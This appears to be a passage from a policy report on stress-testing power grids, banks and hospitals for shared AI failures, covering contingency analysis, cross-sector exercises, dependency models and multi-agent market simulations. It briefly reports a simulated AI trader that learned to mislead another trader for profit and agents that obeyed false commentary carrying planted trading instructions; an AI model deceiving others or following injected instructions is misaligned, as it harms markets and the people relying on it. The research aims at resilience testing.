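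Human operators also rely on software to know what is happening. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout in North America, an alarm system failed at an Ohio utility, and its operators did not realise this for more than an hour. The regional coordinator's contingency analysis was also unavailable for much of that afternoon, partly because its model had the wrong status for a line. The operators had the experience and authority to act, but they lacked the information they needed to recognise that they should.

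AI could make this dependence stronger. When a forecast, a risk score and a recommended action all come from the same model, an operator may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. A drill can check for this by giving operators a biased forecast along with accurate measurements and recording when they begin to doubt the forecast. Large exercises such as GridEx rehearse the wider response, but a simulator in one control room is enough for this test.

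### Adding shared errors without an endless list

Grid engineers count everything that one fault disconnects as one contingency. They can treat AI errors the same way, so the list needs only one contingency for each shared model, data source or setting, in which all its users go wrong together. If an inventory contains 30 shared items and each can be wrong in two directions, such as too high or too low, this produces 60 cases, which is far more manageable than the more than a billion possible combinations of the items.

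Next, the engineers remove the cases that are too small to matter. Suppose the grid already holds enough reserves for a sudden loss of 1,500 MW, and 40 of the 60 cases would change supply or demand by less than that. The engineers can set those 40 aside after checking that none would overload a local line, which can happen with a much smaller change. They should also check whether the small cases depend on the same upstream supplier. Four forecasting vendors might each affect only 500 MW, but if all four use the same weather feed, a fault in the feed could affect 2,000 MW.

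That leaves 20 cases to combine with physical failures. The three-line network shows why this step matters, since it could cope with a 100 MW forecast error or the loss of Line 1, but not both at once. If the engineers pair each case with the 50 most serious physical contingencies, they get 1,000 combinations, which take ten seconds to run at a hundredth of a second each. Stability studies take much longer, so engineers can reserve them for the cases in which equipment acts within seconds.

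| Shared cause | Change to make in the model | When to run it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand forecast is too low | Raise demand in every area that uses it | The day before, and again in time to start slow power stations |
| Wind forecast is too high | Reduce output at every wind farm it covers | The day before |
| Battery software makes the wrong decision | Switch every battery it controls from supplying to charging | In real time, with a stability study in advance |
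| Data centres share a protection setting | Remove every site with that setting near the fault | In real time, with a stability study in advance |
| AI screening overlooks dangerous contingencies | Run the full list without the AI | At regular intervals and after each update |

The engineers also have to decide how large each error should be. Past forecast errors are a reasonable starting point, but the correlation between errors on normal days may be lower than the correlation after a faulty update. For the five areas, the engineers could assume a correlation of 1 and test a shortfall of 7,500 MW. If the grid fails the test, they can reduce the shortfall in steps until the grid passes, to find how much shared error it can tolerate.

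Physical limits usually cap the effect of errors in control software. A battery cannot supply or draw more than its rated power, so the sum of the ratings gives the worst case. For the data centres, Wharton's presentation lists maximum loads of about 4,248 MW and 2,186 MW in the two main areas of northern Virginia. If both areas lost all their load at once, the total loss would be about 6,400 MW. The two maximums may not occur at the same time, so the real total could be smaller, but 6,400 MW is a safer starting point than assuming that the July loss was the largest possible.

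Engineers can use NERC's distinction between planning and extreme events to control the cost. They can first treat a shared AI error as an extreme event, which they must study but need not fully guard against. If tests or near misses show that the error is more likely than they thought, they can reclassify it as a planning event, which has stricter requirements. The weakness is that a company can leave a serious extreme event unresolved for years. Cheap precautions, such as keeping a second forecast or having sites use different settings, are worth taking even before the error is reclassified.

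Someone also needs to be responsible for the list. A vendor may know which batteries run its software but not what would happen to the grid if they all switched together, while the grid operator can study the effect on the grid but may not know which batteries share software. In the data-centre cases, NERC learned about the counting rule only by talking to the data-centre owners after the demand had disappeared. If contracts required vendors to report major updates before installing them, operators could rerun the relevant cases first. If an urgent security fix cannot wait, the vendor could install it on a few sites at a time, so that a mistake would at first affect a few hundred megawatts instead of 6,000.

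## Running an exercise across several sectors

A grid operator can rerun its studies with a bad forecast, and a central bank can run a SWES with faulty trading models, but in both tests everything outside the sector keeps working. The grid operator assumes it can phone the power stations, and the banks assume they have electricity. Real faults often spread from one sector to another. On 20 October 2026, a power failure in one of Google Cloud's London zones caused problems for customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut, as King (2026) reports in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*. The failure also disrupted courts and websites, according to Neely (2026) in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*.

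### What each sector takes for granted

Phone masts usually have batteries, but these can run down within hours, so a phone company plans for a power cut on the assumption that the grid operator will soon restore supply. To restore it, the grid operator has to communicate with power stations and substations, partly over links that it may rent from the phone company. Each company's plan is sensible if the other's works, so testing either company alone would not reveal that they depend on each other.

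Fallbacks cause a similar problem when several sectors choose the same one. Suppose a bank, a hospital group and a grid operator's forecasting vendor would all switch to the same rival AI model, whose provider has spare capacity for 1,000 requests a minute. The bank would send 600, the hospital group 500 and the vendor 200. The provider could handle any one of them, but not the combined 1,300. The financial regulator sees only the bank's 600 and the health ministry only the hospitals' 500, so both could approve plans that cannot work at the same time. Participants may also be counting on the same IT contractor's engineers. Somebody then has to decide whom the engineers help first, and no single sector's regulator has authority over all the participants.

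Some evidence suggests that firms overlook such overlaps. The FCA and the Ministry of Defence ran a simulated attack with about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence, and the FCA's *Defence, Security, and Resilience Lab* summarises the lessons. Firms may understand their own weaknesses, but they felt less confident about spotting shared ones, such as a cable route or software supplier that several of them use. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in December 2026 that many of the plans firms had designed alone failed once the attack began, according to YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026). The published lessons do not identify those plans. The discussion was held under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. That probably made them more candid, but it means outsiders have little evidence beyond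 the organiser's account.

A joint exercise leaves less time for each organisation. With 120 people taking part, nobody can work through one bank's payment backlog hour by hour. It therefore makes sense to finish the single-sector tests first and use their results, such as the bank's 600 requests a minute, in the joint exercise.

### The procedure

1. Map the dependencies. The organisers ask each participant what it needs from other sectors, how long it could manage without each service, and who depends on it in turn. Then they compare the answers. If a hospital needs its bank's payroll service back within a day and the bank has never heard of that deadline, the organisers have found a gap before the exercise starts.
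2. Invite providers and regulators. The AI company whose model fails should attend, and so should its cloud host and the rival to which most participants plan to switch. There is a precedent in cloud computing. In November 2024, Asia-Pacific financial regulators and global cloud companies held a tabletop exercise on a severe cloud incident. It helped them understand one another's response plans and identify possible steps for supervisors, according to Mondo Visione's *First Cloud Resilience Crisis Management Exercise By APAC Financial Regulators* (2024). An exercise that includes hospitals and the grid also needs their regulators and a government department that can set priorities between sectors.
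3. Assign roles. Players make the decisions, controllers run the script and stand in for anyone absent, and observers take notes. The players should be the people who would be on duty, including the night shift, because a chief executive may not know how to reach the grid control room. Each sector sits in its own room, so information reaches another sector only if somebody sends it.
4. Release information in stages. Each room gets only what it would see at that point in a real incident. The controllers hold back the diagnosis until somebody works it out or the script's latest time arrives.
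5. Cut off a normal communication channel, without warning and when people most need it. In November 2026, Microsoft's outage took down many organisations' email and messaging together. Participants who keep their emergency phone numbers in a shared online folder may find that they have lost those too.
6. Record decisions and times. All sectors need the same definitions, or a bank may report that it "switched" when it took the decision and a hospital when the new tool was working. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) makes a related case for exercise criteria that government agencies and infrastructure operators share.
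7. Debrief on the same day. Each sector explains what it believed at each stage and what it thought the others were doing, and the controllers reveal what was true. After the Danish test of the securities market, authorities and firms decided to write a joint playbook and set up a group on crisis communications, according to GRC Report's *Danish Cyber Stress Test Spurs New Financial Sector Resilience Measures*.

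The table applies steps 4 to 6 to the Monday scenario, in which a faulty AI update biases the work of banks, grid operators and hospitals.

| Scenario time | Message from the controllers | Who receives it | What observers record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | Something looks slightly wrong | A bank, a grid control room and a hospital, each with its own clue | When anyone first contacts another sector |
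| 15:00 at the latest | The AI company confirms the fault | Everyone | When each organisation decides to switch and when its fallback works |
| 15:10 | Email and group chat stop | Everyone | How long the sectors are out of contact |
| 15:30 | Requests at the rival model exceed its capacity by 300 a minute | The rival provider only | Whom it tells, and who sets priorities |
| 16:00 | An IT contractor can help only one customer today | The bank and the hospital, separately | Whether either learns that the other is waiting |

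Contact between sectors can get the fault confirmed sooner. If the hospital and the grid operator share what they have seen at 10:30 and report it together, and the AI company needs an hour to confirm the fault, confirmation comes at 11:30 instead of 15:00. The hospitals in the scenario give 12 patients an hour too low a priority, so learning of the fault 3.5 hours earlier prevents 42 such errors. The grid operator can start a power station that needs four hours and have it ready at 15:30, well before the evening peak.

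Organisers often have to speed up the clock to fit the scenario into a working day, which distorts these measurements. If the scenario runs at twice normal speed, a 20-minute discussion appears to take 40 minutes. Organisers can instead run the critical periods in real time, such as the hour after 10:00 and the hour after the AI company's announcement, and skip the quiet hours between them.

### A two-sector dependency model

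The inoperability input-output model roughly estimates how much the links between sectors add to a shock. Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer, and his colleagues developed it in the early 2000s from the economist Wassily Leontief's tables of what industries buy from one another. Inoperability is the share of its normal output that a sector fails to deliver, so 0 means full output and 1 means none.

Suppose an AI fault directly costs telecoms 10% of its output and electricity 5%. Telecoms also loses 0.3 of whatever electricity loses, and electricity loses 0.2 of whatever telecoms loses. If t and e are the total losses of telecoms and electricity, then

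t = 0.10 + 0.3e

e = 0.05 + 0.2t

Substituting the second equation into the first gives t = 0.115 + 0.06t, so t = 0.115/0.94, or about 12.2%. Electricity then loses 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1223, or about 7.4%. Passing the losses back and forth one step at a time gives the same totals.

| Stage | Telecoms | Electricity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct losses only | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| After one exchange | 11.5% | 7.0% |
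| After two exchanges | 12.1% | 7.3% |
| Final total | 12.2% | 7.4% |

Suppose the phone companies' impact tolerance is a loss of 12%. They pass a test of their own fault alone, which causes a loss of 10%. They also pass if the organisers add the direct effect of losing electricity, which raises the loss to 11.5%. They fail only when the test also includes how their own disruption affects the grid and how that in turn affects them.

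Planners can also use the model to compare remedies. If better batteries at phone masts cut the first coefficient from 0.3 to 0.15, total losses fall to about 11.1% for telecoms and 7.2% for electricity. This brings the phone companies within their tolerance. The grid operator also benefits from batteries it did not pay for, which is an argument for sharing the cost.

For any number of sectors, the equations become q = Aq + c, where c lists the direct losses, q lists the total losses, and the matrix A holds the coefficients. The solution is q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix. The results can be very sensitive to A. With coefficients of 0.8 and 0.7 instead of 0.3 and 0.2, the same direct losses would produce total losses of about 32% for telecoms and 27% for electricity.

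These coefficients are hard to obtain. Analysts often derive them from economic tables, which measure dependence by money spent. A hospital may spend a tiny share of its budget on triage software, so the tables would show little dependence on it even if the hospital relies on it heavily.

The basic model also leaves out time. If mast batteries last four hours, a power cut barely affects the phone network until they run out and then affects it severely, but the coefficient is 0.3 throughout. Later versions add a recovery rate for each sector, which helps with the repair phase but does not by itself reproduce the delayed failure when a battery runs out.

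Losses are also strictly proportional, whereas real equipment often has thresholds. The three-line network in the grid example could lose any one line without cutting anyone off, but losing two would black out the city. A coefficient fitted to small faults would therefore underestimate the losses from a large one.

Substitution can make the model overstate or understate the loss. If control rooms can use radio when the phones fail, the loss is smaller than the model predicts. But the equations put no limit on shared fallbacks, so the model understates the loss if both sectors planned to use the same rival AI model and that AI model has room for only one.

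An exercise can supply better numbers than the economic tables. The organisers can ask the phone companies how much service they would lose after one, six and 24 hours if electricity supply fell by 5%, and then if it fell by 20%. If the losses at 20% are much more than four times those at 5%, there is a threshold somewhere between the two, and the organisers should set the scenario's shock near it.

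### What organisers have tested so far

An exercise crosses sectors if organisations from at least two sectors have to make decisions that affect each other. Banks that discuss a power cut among themselves are still in a single-sector exercise. In a scenario, attackers may use AI or attack it, or an AI service may go wrong without an attacker. None of the published scenarios below includes the third case.

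| Exercise | Did it cross sectors? | AI in the published scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G7 cross-border exercise, May 2026 | No: several countries, but only financial authorities | None mentioned |
| G7 frontier AI drills, agreed October 2026 | Not as planned so far | Attackers use it |
| UK cloud exercise, October 2026 | No: finance, with a failed cloud provider | None mentioned |
| UK authorities' exercise, planned for December 2026 | No: financial authorities | Part of several simultaneous cyber incidents |
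| GridEx VIII, North America, November 2025 | Yes: electricity, government and other infrastructure | None mentioned |
| FCA and Ministry of Defence exercise, findings published September 2026 | Partly: finance, government and defence | None mentioned |
| Quantum Dawn VIII, United States, November 2025 | No: finance, with shocks from outside | A topic for attack and defence |
| Singapore's infrastructure defence exercise, November 2026 | Yes: defenders of essential services | Attackers use it |
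| US cybersecurity agency's AI tabletops, 2024 | Partly: government and AI companies | Attackers target it |

Most recent exercises involve financial authorities. In the G7's cross-border exercise on 18 May 2026, finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities responded to a simulated cyber attack on all seven countries. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE) Press Release* (2026) says the exercise tested improvements identified in earlier simulations. It announces a long-term strategy for more frequent exercises but gives no specific lessons. The 2024 exercise included private firms as well as 23 authorities, according to Banque de France.

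In Bangkok in October, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to hold the frontier AI drills. *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have not announced a date. *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (InternetUA, 2026) says the drills will test how well ministries and central banks detect threats, share information and coordinate, with particular attention to attackers who use advanced AI. Private financial firms may join, depending on the scenario. The reported plans do not mention power companies, hospitals or AI developers.

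The UK's October exercise came closer to a shared technical failure. The industry group CMORG simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter, which doesn't report any lessons. Such a failure would also disable any AI model hosted there, so the script could test an AI outage with little change, though it would need much more to test silent degradation. CMORG's 2024 exercise was more severe, simulating an infrastructure failure that required the whole financial sector to shut down and restart, according to FF News' *SIMEX 24*.

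The real Google Cloud failure in the same month provides a kind of evidence that exercises cannot. Neely points out that Monzo had built a completely separate backup bank for this kind of event, and concludes that the damage elsewhere resulted as much from design as from bad luck. Regulators could compare firms' actual recovery times that day with what those firms had said in exercises.

The UK's financial authorities plan to rehearse in December how they would coordinate during several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. The exercise could include a model that fails without being attacked, but Business Quarter describes the incidents as a cybersecurity matter.

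GridEx, which NERC and its information-sharing centre run every two years, is the clearest cross-sector example. Organisations respond to a common scenario from their own sites, and executives hold a separate tabletop exercise. According to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*, the 2023 exercise involved more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations, including gas and telecoms companies and the US and Canadian governments. They spent two days working on how to restore the grid after a severe cyber and physical attack.

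Participation rose by nearly 50% for GridEx VIII in November 2025, SecurityWeek reports, partly because organisers had added easier ways to join. The number of small and medium-sized utilities taking part grew by 70%. The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reports recommendations that military bases and their industry partners build a common picture of the electricity that critical defence sites need, and that regional grid coordinators improve communication with the council that represents the electricity industry. Both recommendations concern what one organisation knows about another, which a utility would struggle to test alone.

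The FCA's scenario affected several sectors at once, with false satellite navigation signals, damaged subsea cables and a cyber attack on a cable landing station. But the FCA lists only finance, government and defence among the participants. If no cable or satellite company took part, the participants had to guess how long repairs would take, much as banks have to guess when no AI provider takes part in an exercise.

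Quantum Dawn VIII, run by the US securities industry trade body SIFMA, had the same limit. Nearly 1,000 participants faced a simulated hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a key market institution and a cyber attack by a state, all at the same time (SIFMA, 2026). SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* reports that the sector was confident in its resilience, but that individual members could improve their understanding of some systemic risks. The FCA reached much the same conclusion from a different scenario in another country, which makes it more likely that this gap in understanding is general.

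Two governments have put AI at the centre of an exercise. In Singapore, defenders faced hundreds of AI agents that could take control of a simulated network within hours, as Kong (2026) reports in *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time*. Defenders also used AI tools to prepare. The exercise was a demanding test of speed, but the defenders knew they had an opponent. It therefore did not test whether people notice a problem without warning, as a nurse with two oddly ranked patients would have to.

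Two tabletop exercises run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2024 came closer to simulating an AI failure. Microsoft hosted the first in June, and the AI company Scale AI hosted the second in September. About 150 people from US agencies, AI companies and foreign governments took part across the two exercises. In the second, participants responded to a security incident affecting an AI system in financial services. CISA used lessons from the exercises to write a playbook on how companies and agencies can share information about such incidents, which it published in January 2025. Having AI companies take part is the feature most worth copying. However, the exercises still assumed an attacker, and AI systems have changed a great deal since 2024.

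GridEx may be the easiest place to test an unannounced failure. It already brings in many of the organisations that such a test needs, and the next edition is due in 2027, according to the American Public Power Association. Its organisers could give several utilities the same biased demand forecast on the first morning without telling anyone, then record how long it takes for one control room to phone another.

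## Simulating many AI agents together

Organisers of an exercise such as GridEx can watch how the people in the room react, but they can't observe AI agents this way. A bank's treasurer, for example, can only guess what the bank's trading agent would do after a 3% fall in prices. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) warned central bankers in August that people may be unable to understand or reliably anticipate what AI agents will do. Organisers can instead run the agents in a simulation and observe how they respond.

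The agents in a simulation move the price with their orders, and all of them see the new price in the next round, whereas a single copy trading against recorded prices has no effect on them. A computer can run many rounds in the time a SWES needs for one, and the organisers can repeat the same bad day with a single detail changed.

### The parts of a simulation

| Part | What it contains | Main choices |
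| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | The rules that turn actions into results, such as how orders move a price | A detailed market or a simple formula; one asset or many |
| Agents | The models, their instructions and their starting cash | Real language models or formulas; one model or several |
| Shared information | What all the agents see | Prices, news, other agents' actions; how old the information is |
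| Shock | The event under test | Sudden or gradual; true news or false |
| Measures | What counts as harm | Pricing errors, falls in price, unfinished work |

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulates a stock market with an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that stay open until somebody accepts them. Other researchers move the price with a one-line formula. The order book is closer to a real exchange, but it has more settings to guess and makes surprising results harder to trace to their cause.

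Most researchers write their own instructions for the agents. A stress test would ideally use the firms' own agents, which firms may not want to hand over. Firms could keep their agents in-house if the authority ran the simulated market on its own computers, sent prices and news to a copy of each firm's agent, and received only orders in return.

The organisers again need a comparison run that replaces the AI with simple trading rules or random traders, because the design of the simulated market could itself cause a crash.

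### How alike AI models are

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measures how alike AI models are by giving seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between the asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Each model answered each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

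Any sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value, so it is harmless for models to agree on that. The researchers therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and true value, and subtracted that part of its trades. They then calculated how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models. These remainders include reactions to trends and analysts' views.

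More capable pairs of models had more strongly correlated remainders. A pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company together explained 48% of the variation in the correlations when capability was measured by users' votes, and 58% when it was measured by an exam-style benchmark. Capability was a significant predictor both times (p = 0.001 or less), but coming from the same company was not (p = 0.39 and 0.28). Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models may converge because they learn from overlapping data or because companies train them towards answers that people prefer, but they did not test either explanation.

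The result for providers is weaker than it looks. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same company. With three pairs, even a fairly large provider effect could go undetected. The 21 pairs are also not independent, since each model appears in six of them.

The size of the correlation is easier to accept because other research gives similar figures. The variance of one model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. By the variance formula for correlated errors, this implies a correlation of about 0.48, slightly above the 0.38 to 0.46 that Chen found for models' mistakes. Ross and colleagues also cite a study of more than 350 models, in which models agreed on about 60% of incorrect answers. That study attributed the agreement to shared architectures, so a model's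 origins may matter more than the provider result suggests.

### A market with true and false news

Ross and colleagues next put three of the models into a simulated market for one asset. The asset's true value was $100 for the first third of the 100 rounds, then $120, then $90. Each market contained AI traders, all running the same model, and "noise traders", which buy and sell at random. The researchers varied the AI traders' share and ran each combination five times.

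The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. This held for all three models, and also when the agents received eight pieces of vague and contradictory commentary every round. The agents reacted in the same way, but to accurate information, so their agreement corrected the price faster.

The researchers then replaced the vague commentary with eight false items per round, each saying that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower figure. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the error in a market of random traders.

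Suppose the true value has just risen to $120 while the price is still $100, so an agent should buy. If the agent believes the commentary, it cuts its $120 estimate to between $84 and $96, concludes that the asset is overpriced, and sells. Every other agent has read the same commentary, so adding agents increases the error.

| Model | Extra units ordered per $1 of mispricing | Average pricing error, first experiment | Orders in the right direction, false commentary |
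| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash family | 1.51 | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 42% |

The last two columns cover markets with only AI traders. With the vague commentary, all three models traded in the right direction every time. Sonnet is the most capable of the three on the benchmarks and did worst in both experiments, which fits the paper's title. But three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six.

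The experiment with commentary ran each combination three times, for at most 108 runs in all. The simulated market had a single asset and a fixed rule for moving its price, whereas real markets have many linked assets, and buyers and sellers who come and go. No simulated market mixed several AI models, so the simulation did not test whether a variety of models helps. By December 2026, all three models were well behind the best available.

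The news feed was the most artificial part. Unlike the false White House report of 2013, the commentary continued for all 100 rounds and nobody contradicted it. The commentary also included instructions on how to trade, so the experiment partly measured whether the agents followed instructions. Organisers could drop the instructions, show the false items to only some agents, or add a denial after ten rounds. They could also let agents write the news. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes a simulated trader that controlled posts on a social feed. This trader learned to mislead another trader that followed the feed, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

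### Studies that point elsewhere

Identical models do not always act together. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, describes simulations in which AI investors decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. Withdrawals hurt the investors who stay, so when the fund is neither clearly healthy nor clearly failing, an investor's best choice depends on what the others do. In that middle range, language models with identical prompts formed different beliefs about one another, and only some withdrew. Simpler algorithms that learn by trial and error acted together. When the fund could default, a few bad experiences led them to withdraw too often, even from a healthy fund.

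The two studies are compatible. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model before comparing models, which removes much of the randomness in a single answer. A real agent usually acts on one answer, so the correlation between individual trades is probably lower than 0.48. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* also covers experiments at the Federal Reserve in which language models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information.

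*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) disputes that shared models are the main danger. It simulated AI advisers managing money for many clients, using 33 years of real share returns. The advisers' views were so similar that they counted as about 2.0 independent investors, but concentrating clients on fewer AI providers did not increase market-wide selling. The selling occurred when many accounts simultaneously triggered automatic rules, such as one that halves a client's shares after a 15% loss. Together, varying the rules' settings, spreading sales over several days and adding a circuit breaker cut the worst falls by 63%, while spreading clients across more providers changed them by 0.2%.

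Kohli's agents are equations, with some settings taken from research on language models, and their design partly determines the result. Each client has a target percentage of equities, and the AI's views can shift the portfolio only slightly around it, so when agents agree, they mostly move money from one stock to another. If real agents could decide to sell everything, their agreement could matter much more. The finding about automatic selling rules is still useful because a firm can change such a rule far more easily than it can replace its AI model.

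### Crowding onto a recovered server

Outside finance, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies a problem close to the overwhelmed fallback. Each agent has one job and chooses between two servers. Server A has failed and recovered, but the status report still lists it as down. In the final round, server A can handle six jobs and server B two, so the group can finish eight of the nine remaining jobs.

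When the researchers showed every agent a true record that A was working again, four of the five models sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A. They completed about six jobs while B went unused. Crowding onto A was also worse for the individual agents, because if eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to B and completed 4.88 jobs on average. Nine agents choosing independently with the best possible odds would complete an average of 7.40.

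The researchers then added a number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The figures are average jobs completed. Different numbers led two of the models to choose differently and had little or no effect on the others. In a stress test, the recovered server could represent a rival AI provider whose status page reports that it is working again while forty firms' agents are waiting. The report would be true, but the agents could still overload the provider by all switching to it at once. A firm that tested its agent alone would see it correctly choose the working service, but would not see the overload.

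Using a variety of models does not reliably prevent overload either. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, simulated seven devices competing for limited capacity, as monitors and pumps on a hospital ward might compete for one wireless channel. When there was capacity for more than about half the devices, a mix of models that learned from experience almost eliminated overload. With less capacity, the mix caused overload more often than identical devices did.

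That comparison makes the identical devices look better than they would in practice, because Johnson set them to transmit with exactly the right probability for the available capacity, which a real device would not know. The language models were also tiny by current standards, though Johnson cites a separate test in which larger commercial models did worse in the same game. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar race among five agents that share a server, where requests that make sense individually can overload it.

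### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a simulation project called Project Logos on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will place language models in a simulated financial market as portfolio managers and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The central banks want to see how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

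The comparison with fixed rules is a strength because it could separate the effect of AI from the effect of everybody following similar strategies. BIS's *Project Logos* poster also lists plans to study how stress amplifies the agents' behaviour and to test interventions. The partners intend to produce a working prototype and a report.

BIS lists the project as ongoing and has posted no results. In late November, Business Quarter still described it as the Bank of England's way of examining autonomous trading. The project studies how managers divide money between investments, so it will probably provide little information about payments or about trading systems that act within seconds.

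### How prompts, versions and rules change the result

Small changes to a prompt can reverse a finding. When Ezaki and colleagues added 69 words explaining that server A could recover, GPT-6 Luna's share of missed deadlines fell from 60.9% to 6.8%. A reminder of about the same length that repeated rules already in the prompt reduced it only to 51.6%. The layout of a status report also affected results. In one test, 1.4% of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried the recovered server when they saw a compact report, but 99.3% did when a longer report gave the same capacity figures with separate times for each server. In Vidler's simulated market, all trading stopped when the language model had even a slight bias against trading.

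For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees sent AI agents to trade books on their behalf. The company re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. Results can also vary even when the setup stays the same. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated one condition on separate occasions, the rate at which GPT-6 Luna chose server A ranged from 27% to 52%.

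Results also vary with market rules. Kohli compared AI advisers that check risk every day with traditional automated advisers with the same views that review each client every 21 trading days. The worst falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with daily checks.

Organisers should therefore fix the model version, then vary the prompt, the model and the market rules one at a time and publish the range of results. They also need enough runs to detect crashes. If a crash occurs in 60% of runs, a set of three runs will miss it about 6% of the time. Sixty runs without a crash are enough to rule out a crash rate above 5% at 95% confidence.

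Sixty runs with 100 agents and 100 rounds require 600,000 decisions, and testing ten prompts raises that to 6 million. Organisers can reduce the number of decisions the language models make by giving them a few hundred situations, fitting simple rules to their answers, and running the simulation with those rules. They would then return to the language models wherever the rules predict trouble. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), a study of how social conventions spread, calls simulations of society with language models "emerging but still unreliable" and cites researchers who favour such combined designs.

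### Checking a simulation against reality

The easiest check is whether a simulated market looks like a real one. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 AI investors, reproduced two well-known features of share prices: extreme moves are more common than a normal distribution predicts, and turbulent days come in clusters. A realistic simulation must pass this test, but passing proves little, because much simpler simulations without AI can produce both features.

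As a harder check, Kohli built an index to forecast the next period's worst falls and tested it on data not used to build it. The index explained 56% of the variation, while the concentration of providers explained none. But the test data came from the same simulation, which Kohli ran as 240 different economies. The result therefore shows that the index works in Kohli's model, but not whether the model resembles a real market.

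Researchers can also replay past events in a simulation. In Kohli's replay of the 2020 crash, AI advisers holding 10% of the market would have deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. Nobody can check that figure, because few such advisers existed in 2020. If a replay uses a language model, the model's training data may also include accounts of the crash, so hindsight could affect its decisions. The organisers can disguise names and dates, or use events more recent than the training data.

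The best check is to compare simulated agents with real ones. A firm whose agent traded on a turbulent day can give a copy of that agent the same prices and news and see whether the copy places similar orders. If the copy sells twice as much as the original, the organisers know roughly how far to trust the rest of the simulation.

Doing this for a whole market requires data from many firms. Economists have long measured herding by comparing how often investors buy or sell the same shares at the same time with how often this would happen by chance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied such measures to AI agents trading in live markets, and none that recorded coordination between agents at different firms. A regulator could collect the data by asking firms to attach a coded model name to each order an agent places, using the same codes as the inventory.

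## Whether scenario tests can anticipate unforeseen interactions among AI systems

An interaction failure arises from the way systems act on one another, even though each works as designed. A simulation can show interactions only among the agents, channels and rules that its designers included. An exercise with people has a similar limit, because somebody has to write the scenario. Either method therefore seems unlikely to reveal an interaction failure that nobody had imagined.

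However, the organisers do not determine everything that follows the shock they choose. In the first SWES, for example, the firms' answers revealed a mismatch between the funds' borrowing plans and the banks' willingness to lend, which nobody had written into the scenario. A test can therefore expose an unfamiliar interaction even when the shock is familiar, if all the parties to that interaction take part.

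A test might "anticipate" failures in three senses. It might predict what will go wrong and how, find a weakness that could contribute to many different failures, such as a market with too few buyers, or improve people's response to whatever happens. A test that predicts nothing can still be worth running for the weaknesses it finds or the practice it gives.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the classic case against foresight in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another too quickly for anyone to stop the process or find a substitute. When a system has both properties, small faults combine faster than people can make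 sense of them.

His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

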